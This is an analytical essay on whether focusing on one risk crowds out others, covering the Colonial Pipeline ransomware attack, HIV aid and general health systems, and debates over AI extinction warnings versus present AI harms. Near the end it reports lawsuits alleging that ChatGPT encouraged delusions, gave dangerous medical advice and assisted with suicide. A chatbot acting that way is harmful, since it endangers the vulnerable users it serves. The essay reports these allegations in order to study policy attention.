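Preparing for cyber war can also make ordinary users less safe, even when it takes no money from the police. America's National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it to spy for years before telling the company. Someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017. North Korean hackers then used it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals, and Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world.

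### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline Company found a ransom note on its computers. Its pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. Criminals from a group called DarkSide had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password, and had encrypted the company's business systems. Colonial shut the pipeline down to stop the attack from spreading, and it stayed shut for five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, thousands of petrol stations ran dry and several governors declared emergencies.

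Officials had expected this kind of disruption from hostile states or terrorists, although nobody destroyed the pipeline and DarkSide said it only wanted money. Colonial paid about $4.4 million. Police had failed to deal with extortion, and that failure had become a threat to infrastructure.

Panetta's 2012 speech asked Congress for basic security standards for power plants, water treatment works and gas pipelines, and complained that too few companies took even simple precautions. Compulsory standards for fuel pipelines might have removed Colonial's weak login, even if officials had been watching for the wrong attacker, as critics can say. The bill Panetta supported failed in the Senate in 2012 after business groups opposed it, even though its sponsors had made the standards voluntary. The first compulsory federal cybersecurity rules for pipelines came only after the Colonial attack.

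The government then used some of its national security tools against criminals. The Justice Department began coordinating ransomware cases centrally, as it already did with terrorism, and the FBI recovered most of the bitcoin Colonial had paid. Cyber Command had grown partly because of fears of a cyber Pearl Harbor, and by the end of 2021 its head had confirmed that the military was acting against ransomware gangs too.

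Ransomware still hit 14 of the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors in 2025, SC Media (2026) reports. Victims reported just over $32 million in ransomware losses, less than 0.5% of the losses from investment scams, although the ransomware figure excludes the cost of lost business. Investment scams, which take individuals' savings but don't shut down pipelines, were slower to attract the White House's attention. By the time the FBI published its figures for 2025, however, the president had also signed an order against cybercrime, fraud and foreign scam centres.

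## Single-disease programmes and general health systems

Foreign aid for health is better documented than cyber budgets, whose records are too patchy to show which programmes lost money to others. Donors report where their grants go, and survey teams regularly ask mothers in poor countries what care they received. Researchers have used these records to test a long-standing complaint that campaigns against one disease weaken the ordinary clinics that treat all the others. Most of the evidence concerns HIV, which for years received more aid than any other disease.

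### Alma-Ata and the selective alternative

In September 1978 delegates from 134 countries met in Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, for a conference organised by the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the UN children's fund. Their declaration called for an acceptable level of health for everyone by 2000, to be achieved through primary health care. Such care meant general services near people's homes, such as treatment of common illnesses, vaccination, care for mothers and a supply of basic drugs. It also included clean water, enough food and health education, and local people would help plan it.

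A year later Julia Walsh and Kenneth Warren argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that poor countries could not afford all this any time soon. They ranked infections by how much death and illness they caused and how cheaply health workers could prevent or treat them. They recommended starting with a few measures, including childhood vaccines, breastfeeding, malaria drugs for feverish children and a solution of salts and sugar for diarrhoea. They called this selective primary health care and presented it as an interim strategy, but UNICEF built its child survival campaign of the 1980s around a similar short list.

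Supporters of single-disease programmes could cite the one that had just eliminated smallpox, whose last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Critics could cite an earlier campaign against malaria, which failed partly because many countries had no general clinics to find and treat new cases after the spraying teams left. A single-disease programme can train people quickly, buy drugs in bulk and tell donors exactly what their money achieved. But a child it protects from measles may still die of pneumonia if the nearest clinic has no nurse.

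### Roger England's complaint about HIV

From 1996, combinations of drugs made HIV a manageable disease in rich countries, but very few Africans could get them. Governments set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and in 2003 President George W. Bush launched the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). According to *The effect of facility-based antiretroviral therapy programs on outpatient services*, aid for HIV rose from $1.4 billion in 2000 to $11 billion in 2015, adjusted for inflation.

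*‘Show me the money’*, a study of American health aid between 1995 and 2019, reports that HIV funding for Uganda and Ethiopia in 2003 and 2004 exceeded their governments' entire health budgets. Rwanda received $47 million for HIV but $18 million for malaria, then its leading cause of illness and death. A Rwandan government report described "a gross misallocation of resources".

In *Are we spending too much on HIV?*, the health policy specialist Roger England (2007) made the same complaint about health aid worldwide. He noted that HIV received 21 per cent of this aid in 2004 but accounted for only 5 per cent of the disease burden (years of healthy life lost to early death or disability) in low- and middle-income countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, HIV was the biggest single killer and caused 17.6 per cent of the burden, but it received 40 per cent of the aid. England thought much of the money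 would do more good if spent on bed nets, pneumonia vaccines or family planning.

The case for spending PEPFAR's money on bed nets instead is an argument about opportunity cost. Even if bed nets would have done more good, donors might not have paid for them. PEPFAR had the support of American evangelicals and AIDS activists, who had never campaigned as hard for general clinics.

England also claimed that HIV money was doing damage. He called the response to HIV "the biggest vertical programme in history" and said it drew staff away from other services. He said programmes to stop mothers passing on the virus were creating separate structures when midwives could have offered HIV tests as part of routine care, and that national AIDS commissions and UN agencies were competing with each other for funds and influence.

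### Did HIV money come out of other health aid?

Jeremy Shiffman, an American political scientist, looked for displacement in donors' records in a 2006 study for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. He reported that HIV's share of American aid for health and population rose from 9 to 43 per cent between 1998 and 2003. Over the same period, American funding for strengthening health systems almost vanished.

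His 2008 study covered more donors, and its results were less alarming. HIV's share of health aid rose from about 5 per cent in 1992–93 to about 30 per cent in 2003–05. But total health aid also quadrupled, from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion in constant dollars, according to a Center for Global Development comment on the study. On these figures, health aid for everything except HIV tripled, from about $2.6 billion to $7.8 billion. Aid for other infectious diseases and for health systems grew more slowly than aid for HIV, and only family planning lost money in real terms. The growth in HIV aid may not have caused that loss, since the Bush administration was hostile to some family planning organisations for other reasons.

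Estimates of HIV's share also vary by source. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* cites two for 2007, 23 per cent and 47 per cent.

Aid for other health problems might have grown even more without HIV. Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, tried to estimate this baseline by comparing 44 countries between 1991 and 2007. They checked whether countries whose HIV aid grew unusually fast then received less for other problems than their own history and the worldwide trend would suggest. In simplified form, their model is

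log(aid for another problem) = b × log(HIV aid to the same country) + c × log(HIV aid to all other countries) + other factors.

A negative b means HIV aid displaced other health work within a country, and a negative c means HIV aid to one country took money from other health work elsewhere. Tests of both effects, in the same year and a year later, found no displacement between countries.

In their working paper, Lordan and colleagues found that, within countries, 1 per cent more HIV aid was associated with 0.09 per cent less aid for the health sector in general. Doubling a country's HIV aid would reduce its general health aid by about 6 per cent. They found no significant effect on aid for tuberculosis, possibly because people with HIV are much more likely to develop it, which gives donors a reason to fund both.

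The result for malaria is hard to believe. It implies that 1 per cent more HIV aid in one year cuts malaria aid by 11 per cent the next. If that held for larger changes, doubling HIV aid would eliminate more than 99.9 per cent of malaria aid, yet malaria aid grew while HIV aid grew many times over. HIV may have taken some money from malaria, but the estimate is useless for measuring how much, and it casts some doubt on the rest of the model. All the displacement effects disappeared in countries where no more than 1 per cent of adults had HIV.

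The study had to put maternal care, heart disease and much else into one "other" category, so a loss for one problem could have cancelled out a gain for another. *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* found that chronic illnesses such as heart disease still receive little aid compared with the harm they do. These illnesses may have had few supporters among donors even before HIV aid grew.

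### Clinics declined before the aid arrived

*The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa* (Case and Paxson, 2009) compares care for mothers and children in 119 regions of 14 African countries, where levels of HIV differed. It uses 41 household surveys covering children born between 1988 and 2005. Care got worse where HIV spread most and changed little, or improved, where it remained rare.

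In a region where the share of adults with HIV rose by 10 percentage points, pregnant women became 21 points less likely to have their blood pressure taken at a check-up and 14 points less likely to have a trained person attend the birth. Vaccination against measles and polio was almost 30 points lower than it would have been without HIV. In Malawi, the share of women who had a blood test during antenatal care fell from 54 per cent in 1995 to 20 per cent in 2005.

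Case and Paxson's 2011 study measured the effects of AIDS, although it is sometimes cited as evidence against HIV funding. The decline it found began in the mid-1990s, when there was hardly any AIDS aid. As late as 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving HIV drugs. Case and Paxson thought aid was unlikely to explain much of the decline.

They also tested whether patients were staying away. Mothers with HIV were slightly more likely than others to get antenatal care and to give birth in a clinic, and households in the worst-affected regions had not lost possessions such as radios and bicycles. The problem was therefore more likely in the clinics, where staff were falling ill or leaving and AIDS patients needed more of everyone's time. One weakness is that each country had only one survey with HIV tests, so Case and Paxson had to assume that infections had risen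 in a straight line from zero in 1980. Starting the line in 1985 made the effects somewhat smaller. A model without this assumption showed the same general pattern.

A fair test of whether HIV aid harmed maternity care has to compare places with similar epidemics but different amounts of aid. Between 1995 and 2005, HIV aid rose and maternity care in African clinics got worse, but the epidemic itself could have contributed to the decline.

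In *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery*, Karen Grépin (2012) studied HIV aid to sub-Saharan Africa between 2003 and 2010. She found that in some countries the aid had crowded out childhood vaccinations, especially where health workers were scarcest, but that it may also have increased blood testing during pregnancy. The difference makes sense, because a laboratory that a donor equips for HIV tests can also be used for other blood tests, but vaccinating a child takes a nurse.

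### Nurses, laboratories and paperwork

HIV projects often paid better than government clinics. *Understanding the persistence of vertical (stand-alone) HIV clinics in the health system* reports that managers in Uganda told interviewers PEPFAR had recruited large numbers of health workers specifically for HIV services. Whether this harmed general care depends on where these workers came from and how much general care they still gave. *Analysis of maternal and child health spillover effects in PEPFAR countries* (Gaumer, Crown and colleagues, 2023) cites time studies from several countries in which clinicians PEPFAR paid to work on HIV were able to spend 30 to 40 per cent of their time on other primary care.

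Suppose a district has 40 nurses and an HIV clinic opens with ten, who spend 35 per cent of their time on general care. The nursing time for general care is then

nurses outside the HIV clinic + (nurses in the HIV clinic × 0.35).

If the clinic hires all ten nurses from within the district, the total is 30 + 3.5, or 33.5 nurses, a loss of 16 per cent. If it recruits ten nurses who would otherwise be unemployed or abroad, the total is 43.5, a gain of 9 per cent. A country with few trained nurses is probably closer to the first case, which fits Grépin's finding about vaccination.

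Separate systems also take up staff time. PEPFAR's partners in Uganda, mostly American organisations, sent their figures to a database run by a private American contractor, while the health ministry kept its own database. A clinic may also have to order HIV drugs through one supply chain and everything else through another, so it can be fully stocked with HIV drugs but have no antibiotics.

On the other side, *Impact of global health governance on country health systems* describes how HIV money in Nigeria paid for repairs to dilapidated buildings, vehicles for health services and laboratory equipment. Donors' inspectors visited regularly, so HIV services had to meet standards even when other parts of the same hospital weren't working well. HIV drugs kept nurses and teachers alive and at work, and people on treatment needed fewer hospital beds. If AIDS had been damaging general care as badly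 as Case and Paxson's figures suggest, treating it should have repaired some of the damage.

### Why the studies of PEPFAR disagree

*An assessment of interactions between global health initiatives and country health systems* (2009), by a group the WHO convened, described most of the evidence so far as "speculation and anecdotes". According to IDDO, a research organisation that collects data on infectious diseases, the group wanted programmes such as PEPFAR to give health systems higher priority and include them in their targets. It also asked donors to spend more on both the programmes and health systems, which would avoid the conflict between them if donors agreed. Better studies followed, but their results were contradictory.

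Luboga, Stover and colleagues (2016), in *Did PEPFAR investments result in health system strengthening?*, collected monthly reports from all 112 district health offices in Uganda for 2005 to 2011. They divided the records into three groups by the number of patients on PEPFAR-supported HIV drugs. The table shows the amount of other care that districts provided relative to the group with the fewest such patients, where 1.00 means no difference.

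| | Middle group | Group with most HIV patients on treatment | 95% range for the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visits by children under five | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Tuberculosis tests | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.72–0.85 |
| Births in health facilities | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91–1.00 |

Luboga and colleagues concluded that PEPFAR had made no meaningful difference to other services. That conclusion is reasonable for births, but 22 per cent fewer tuberculosis tests is a big difference in a country with a serious HIV epidemic. PEPFAR may not be the cause, though, because districts with thousands of HIV patients probably differed from those with a few dozen in ways that the study's adjustments for schooling, sanitation and HIV levels did not account for.

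By contrast, *PEPFAR programs linked to more deliveries in health facilities by African women* (Kruk, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2012) found that facilities with more patients on HIV drugs, or with investments such as an on-site laboratory, handled more births to women without HIV. The study covered 257 facilities in eight African countries between 2007 and 2011.

Both results could be true of the same place. Suppose two clinics each deliver 100 babies a year, and HIV money pays for a new laboratory and a repaired maternity ward at one of them. If 20 women then switch to the better clinic, a study comparing the two would find 120 births at the funded clinic and 80 at the other. A study of the whole district would find 200 births, the same as before, even though the 20 women may well have had safer births.

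Researchers from Brandeis University followed clinics in Rwanda for six years. *Study finds HIV/AIDS funding does not undermine health care services* (Medical Xpress, 2012) reports that HIV work had not diverted attention from malaria, measles or malnutrition. Most measures showed no marked harm or benefit, but preventive care improved.

The largest and most favourable study, by Gaumer and colleagues, also from Brandeis, used data from 1990 to 2018 to compare 90 countries that received PEPFAR money with 67 that received little or none. They used difference-in-differences, the same method Nguyen used to study fraud after the FBI moved its agents. They found large improvements in childhood vaccination and in child and maternal mortality, and no sign of crowding out.

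The fall in child deaths is weak evidence that PEPFAR helped other health work. PEPFAR stops mothers from passing HIV to their babies, so child deaths would fall even if care for every other illness stayed the same. Some maternal deaths also result from HIV. Vaccination is a better test, but the comparison is valid only if the two groups of countries had similar trends before PEPFAR. In the analysis that allowed for countries joining at different times, the earlier trends were similar for hepatitis B vaccination in general. For vaccines against measles, tetanus and diphtheria, they were similar only for the countries that received the most money or had to plan most closely with American officials.

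The studies also cover different years. Luboga and colleagues, like Grépin, studied the early rush to get people onto treatment, when PEPFAR mostly bypassed government clinics. In 2008 Congress renewed the programme and told it to strengthen health systems as well. Gaumer and colleagues' data include the following ten years, so PEPFAR may have harmed vaccination in some countries at first and helped it later. Funding is another possible source of bias, since PEPFAR has paid for many of the studies of its own effects, including the one by Luboga and colleagues.

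HIV aid probably did not reduce general health care across Africa overall, and it helped services that could share its laboratories and buildings. But it probably displaced some other health work in places with very few nurses.

### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025 President Trump froze American foreign aid. In March his administration cancelled 83 per cent of United States Agency for International Development (USAID) programmes, and several European governments then cut their aid too. *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions* (Tantum, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that health aid fell by 22 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

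The cuts seem to offer a way to test how HIV projects affected general care. If the projects had been taking nurses from general clinics, some nurses should return when the projects close, and general care should improve. But care should get worse if the clinics had depended on HIV money for laboratories and staff.

Tantum and colleagues visited 34 government health facilities in Zambia in April and May 2025 and surveyed 330 of their workers. Staff at 24 of the facilities (71 per cent) reported changes because of the cuts. Workers described shortages of essential medicines, tests and infection-control supplies, layoffs of colleagues paid by American programmes, and trouble using electronic records. This suggests that general care had relied on the same money.

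Tantum and colleagues had no comparison group, and they asked staff directly whether the American cuts had affected them, which could have led some to blame the cuts for ordinary shortages. More importantly, the United States withdrew other health money along with the HIV money, so general care could have suffered because it lost its own funding. In the 2023 fiscal year USAID had allocated $188 million to HIV in Zambia, $66 million to basic health, including malaria and tuberculosis, and $20 million to maternal and child health and family planning.

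In February 2025 the US government also gave HIV some protection by allowing PEPFAR to resume certain services it considered life-saving, but *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* reports that clinics still closed and drug supplies were interrupted. It cites models that attribute more than 120,000 deaths by November 2025 to the disruption of PEPFAR. *Effects of reductions in US foreign assistance on HIV, tuberculosis, family planning* projects 4.1 million additional AIDS deaths (range 1.6 to 6.6 million) by 2030 if all American funding ended and nobody replaced it.

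Such models show how much HIV programmes were achieving, but they can't test displacement. *Aid cut, lives lost*, for example, estimates maternal deaths in six African countries with a formula that links deaths to health spending. The formula assumes that less money means more deaths, so it could never show general care benefiting when a vertical programme ends.

A cleaner test would use places that lost only HIV funding. Before the 2025 cuts, PEPFAR had withdrawn from some Ugandan districts with few HIV cases, and *The impact of loss of PEPFAR support on HIV services* examined the consequences for HIV care. Comparing vaccination and maternity care in those districts and in similar districts that kept their funding would show more than the 2025 cuts can.

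When an HIV project closes, its nurses can return to general care only if somebody pays them. Tantum and colleagues put Zambia's ratio at one nurse for every 14,900 people, against an ideal of one for every 700, and they cite a projection that the country's total health spending in 2025 would be 10 to 15 per cent below its 2022 level. A health ministry in that position may be unable to hire any of the laid-off nurses, even if it needs them all.

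### When governments have to replace HIV money

Withdrawing aid for one disease can also harm care for others by putting pressure on a government's own budget. Uganda spends less than 3 per cent of its health budget on HIV because donors pay for most of the work. Donors' HIV money may therefore have freed the government to spend its own money on other care, rather than displacing that care. If the donors leave, the government will have to choose between funding HIV care and funding other care.

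Suppose a government spends 3 units of money on HIV and 97 on other health care, and donors add 60 for HIV. The donors then withdraw 30, and the government replaces half of that from its existing budget.

| | HIV | Other health care |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 63 | 97 |
| After the cut | 48 | 82 |

HIV care loses 24 per cent of its money and other care loses 15 per cent, although the donors cut only HIV funding. Governments can hardly avoid replacing some of the HIV money, because people who stop taking HIV drugs become ill again and can infect others.

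The State Department's America First Global Health Strategy, published in September 2025, criticised aid for creating parallel health systems, as Roger England had in 2007. It also said that only about 40 per cent of American health aid paid for supplies and frontline workers. The United States promised to keep funding these in the 2026 fiscal year, then hand responsibility to recipient governments over several years. It planned to negotiate an agreement with each government that would require it to contribute more of its own money.

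In principle, this could fix several of the problems England described. Nurses on the government payroll can treat any patient, and one set of records takes less work than two. But the strategy still concentrated on HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, polio and outbreaks, and the handover began while aid was shrinking.

Kenya signed the first agreement in December 2025. The United States offered up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya agreed to increase its own health spending by $850 million. Kenya could raise that money through taxes or borrowing without cutting other health services. But if it pays for HIV drugs by cutting vaccination or maternity care, ending a vertical programme will have caused the same displacement that critics attributed to the programme's growth.

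## What has been measured in the AI dispute

The AI dispute is too recent to have left records like those on HIV aid, and most of the evidence is about opinion and attention. Researchers have studied budgets, staff and legislative time much less, although the critics' case depends on them at least as much.

### Three experiments with headlines

The most direct test of the distraction claim is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 different people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

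Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the writing style consistent across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

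In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. They then realised that this question might mix up how likely a problem was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the existential headlines affected the answers.

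| What participants rated | Month | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
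| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of 69 P values would probably fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Reading about extinction made AI seem more capable of catastrophe. It did not make AI seem less capable of immediate harm, and in February it made AI seem more capable of that too. In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

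The only result that supports the critics is the fall in perceived impact in May, which just missed statistical significance. It fits BMJ's argument that catastrophe makes smaller harms look trivial by contrast, but the fall did not recur in the larger June sample. The June figures imply a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as big as the one in May is unlikely. Even the May results don't clearly show less concern overall, because immediate harms also seemed somewhat likelier. If someone started at 7 on both scales, likelihood would rise to 7.36 and impact would fall to 6.58, so the product of the two ratings would go from 49 to 48.4.

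These experiments could not detect lost attention because, like the pandemic surveys on climate change, they reminded people of a problem before asking about it. Participants also read five headlines once, while the critics were complaining about months of news coverage. The control group read nothing about AI, so the results include any effect of simply thinking about AI. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

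### Which warnings attract the public

Extinction warnings may be too unpopular to displace much public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most effect on people's desire to act, and messages about existential risk had the least effect in every demographic group. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

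Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to prevent catastrophe, and they recommend building support for that by pointing to everyday harms. This reverses the distraction claim, since people would join the larger cause because they worry about a present harm, as Americans joined the nuclear disarmament movement because they feared fallout. Many of those Americans left after the test ban, and parents who join a campaign because of chatbots may likewise leave once companies have made chatbots safer for children.

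The message tests measured what might mobilise the public, but the critics in 2023 were at least as worried about ministers and funders. An extinction warning could still take up much of a minister's time even if most voters ignored it.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald made the first serious attempt to check the distraction claim against data. He worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to the people worried about extinction. He looked at Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and policy, and called each kind of evidence weak on its own.

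For searches, he assumed in effect that

interest in a present harm = a × interest in extinction risk + b × interest in AI generally + other causes,

where a is the effect he wanted to find. A negative a means that interest in extinction reduces interest in the harm. Most of his estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in extinction seemed to increase searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic, by 0.4 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.20 to 0.59), and for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3. It seemed to reduce searches for copyright by 0.3.

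Among present harms, Grunewald named only copyright as a possible exception, and copyright covers far more than AI. But his estimate for "AI ethics" was also slightly negative (−0.1, interval −0.24 to −0.02). People searched for both subjects more after spring 2023 than before, so any displacement only slowed their growth.

The estimates are valid only if the other causes of interest in extinction are unrelated to the other causes of interest in present harms. Grunewald admitted that this was not true. A Senate hearing on AI, for example, might raise interest in both and hide some displacement of one by the other.

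Critics of the extinction warnings gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan all had sudden jumps. The dispute probably made them better known, because journalists covering the warnings needed someone who disagreed. The increases don't show that the new followers were reading about issues such as biased loan decisions.

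The grants are closer to what the critics feared losing. Grunewald listed awards by the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large American funders of work on present harms. Spreading each award over its term gives these yearly amounts.

| | Awarded in 2021, $ a year | Awarded in 2023, $ a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | 114,000 | 443,000 |
| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute | 333,000 | 550,000 |
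| MacArthur to AI for the People | 100,000 | 175,000 |

In November 2023 ten American foundations also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. There is no sign of a funding shortage in any of this. But foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and Grunewald couldn't rule out that MacArthur had made its 2023 awards before the warnings began. Three recipients are also too few to represent the field.

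His policy evidence was mixed. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". But at Britain's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said existing national and international bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

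Grunewald concluded that the question of distraction was unimportant, because people who agreed about the size of each risk would no longer argue about it. But they might still have to, because two officials who agree that both risks are serious still need to know whether a new programme for one will take inspectors from the other.

### Laws and legislative time

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction claim into four alleged effects of extinction warnings: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

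Swoboda and colleagues judged the distraction claim largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the warnings. Executives were influential in policy before anyone discussed extinction. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues accepted that some measures, such as removing bias from training data, might do nothing against extinction and would then compete with measures that do.

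After four other routes to displacement are ruled out, the simplest one remains, which is that hearings on one subject use up time for another. Swoboda and colleagues rely mainly on Grunewald's data on this point, so their paper adds little independent evidence. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is also weak evidence on this point, because legislators had already spent months on the bill.

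Counts of laws are a better guide to how legislatures spend their time. Stanford University's AI Index counted 49 AI-related laws passed by American states in 2023 and 131 in 2024, many of them about deepfakes. The warnings of 2023 did not stop states from legislating on present harms. But ChatGPT had made legislatures want to deal with AI, so the number might have risen even faster without the warnings.

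California's legislature handled both kinds of bill in the same session. In 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their plans for avoiding catastrophes, and SB 243, which requires safeguards on companion chatbots. He vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted how employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. The legislature had passed SB 7, so the bill did not fail for lack of legislative time. Other bills may have failed earlier for that reason, which could be checked in committee records.

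### Bias leaves the British institute's remit

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the clearest candidate for displacement within a single organisation. The government set it up in November 2023, when extinction warnings were at their most influential. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), named four areas for early testing: misuse by criminals and weapon-makers, the strength of safeguards, loss of human control, and "societal impacts", which included biased outputs, privacy and systemic discrimination. The institute later hired a research director to lead its societal impacts work.

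On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that it was unclear whether anyone still planned to deal with harms such as bias (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

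Kyle (2025) answered this in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on checking that organisations use AI responsibly. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) puts the funding at just over £465,000, shared among four projects. The scheme ended in March 2025, a month after the letter. The institute's budget for 2025–26 was £66 million, about 140 times the scheme's funding.

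That comparison understates the government's work on bias, because public money also paid for RAi UK, a £35 million research programme on responsible AI. Still, the example Kyle chose was about to close, which supports Birtwistle's doubt about whether there was a plan.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. If both were right, the institute had never done much on bias, despite its founding document, and the renaming only made this official. If they were wrong, it gave up work it had been doing. To find out which, we would need figures like those the FBI's auditors had, showing how many of the institute's staff worked on bias in 2024 and what they did afterwards.

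Extinction warnings probably did not cause the AI Security Institute to drop bias from its remit in favour of security. Many of the subjects that gained from the change were present harms, such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which the criminal misuse team was to study. Extinction also remained one concern among several. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six kinds of risk, including autonomous systems escaping control, crime, manipulation and the effects of widespread AI use on society, but not bias.

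Politics explains the timing better. The same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, had urged other governments not to be too cautious. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's message was very similar. The promise to stay away from "freedom of speech" would also have pleased an administration that accused European governments of censorship. The AI Now Institute (2025) saw the renaming as a turn towards defence and national security.

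Without the warnings of 2023, Britain would probably not have set up the institute, which promised to test the most advanced models for bias. The warnings may therefore have led to that promise. Ministers later withdrew it for other reasons.

### After September 2026

Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026 after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction (Center for AI Safety newsletter, *AISN #81*, September 2026). If such warnings displace work on present harms, that work should have slowed in the following months.

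One prominent case suggests it did not. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports complaints that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built protections for younger users.

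The suits are still weak evidence. Florida had already sued in June, and lawyers usually need months to prepare such a case, so the states had probably begun before September. Lawsuits about children also don't show that anyone is still working on biased hiring software. Trippenbach and colleagues found that children are one of the subjects that move people most, so child safety may draw more attention away from bias than extinction does.

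Spending figures are harder to interpret. On 24 October the British government announced a package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says will spread AI's benefits, help British companies grow and protect the country from threats. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £621 million in itemised spending, two-thirds of it for four security programmes, including £70 million for a centre on software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield". Much of the security spending would help against present crime as well as future catastrophe, and its two-thirds share doesn't show that anything else was cut.

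It is too early to look for an effect on laws. California's legislature finished its session on 31 August, most other state legislatures do not meet until January, and Congress has been busy with the November elections. The 2027 sessions will be a better test. A slowdown in laws on present harms would then be some evidence of crowding out if states where extinction dominated the debate passed fewer of them than similar states where it did not.

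### Comparisons with climate change

People on both sides have used environmental policy to argue about AI. Defenders of warnings about AI extinction risk sometimes claim that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald doubted this, and suggested that such complaints are rare because almost everyone who cares about local environmental damage also accepts the case for preventing climate change. Many people who work on AI's present harms reject the case for worrying about extinction, so they have more reason to complain.

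Swoboda and colleagues, following Grunewald, defend the British summit's emphasis on extreme risks by comparing it to climate summits, which discuss global warming and leave air pollution to national governments. The comparison works less well for AI because its present harms are less local than air pollution. Delhi's air pollution comes mostly from northern India, but an American company can sell the same biased hiring tool in fifty countries, few of which can make the company change it.

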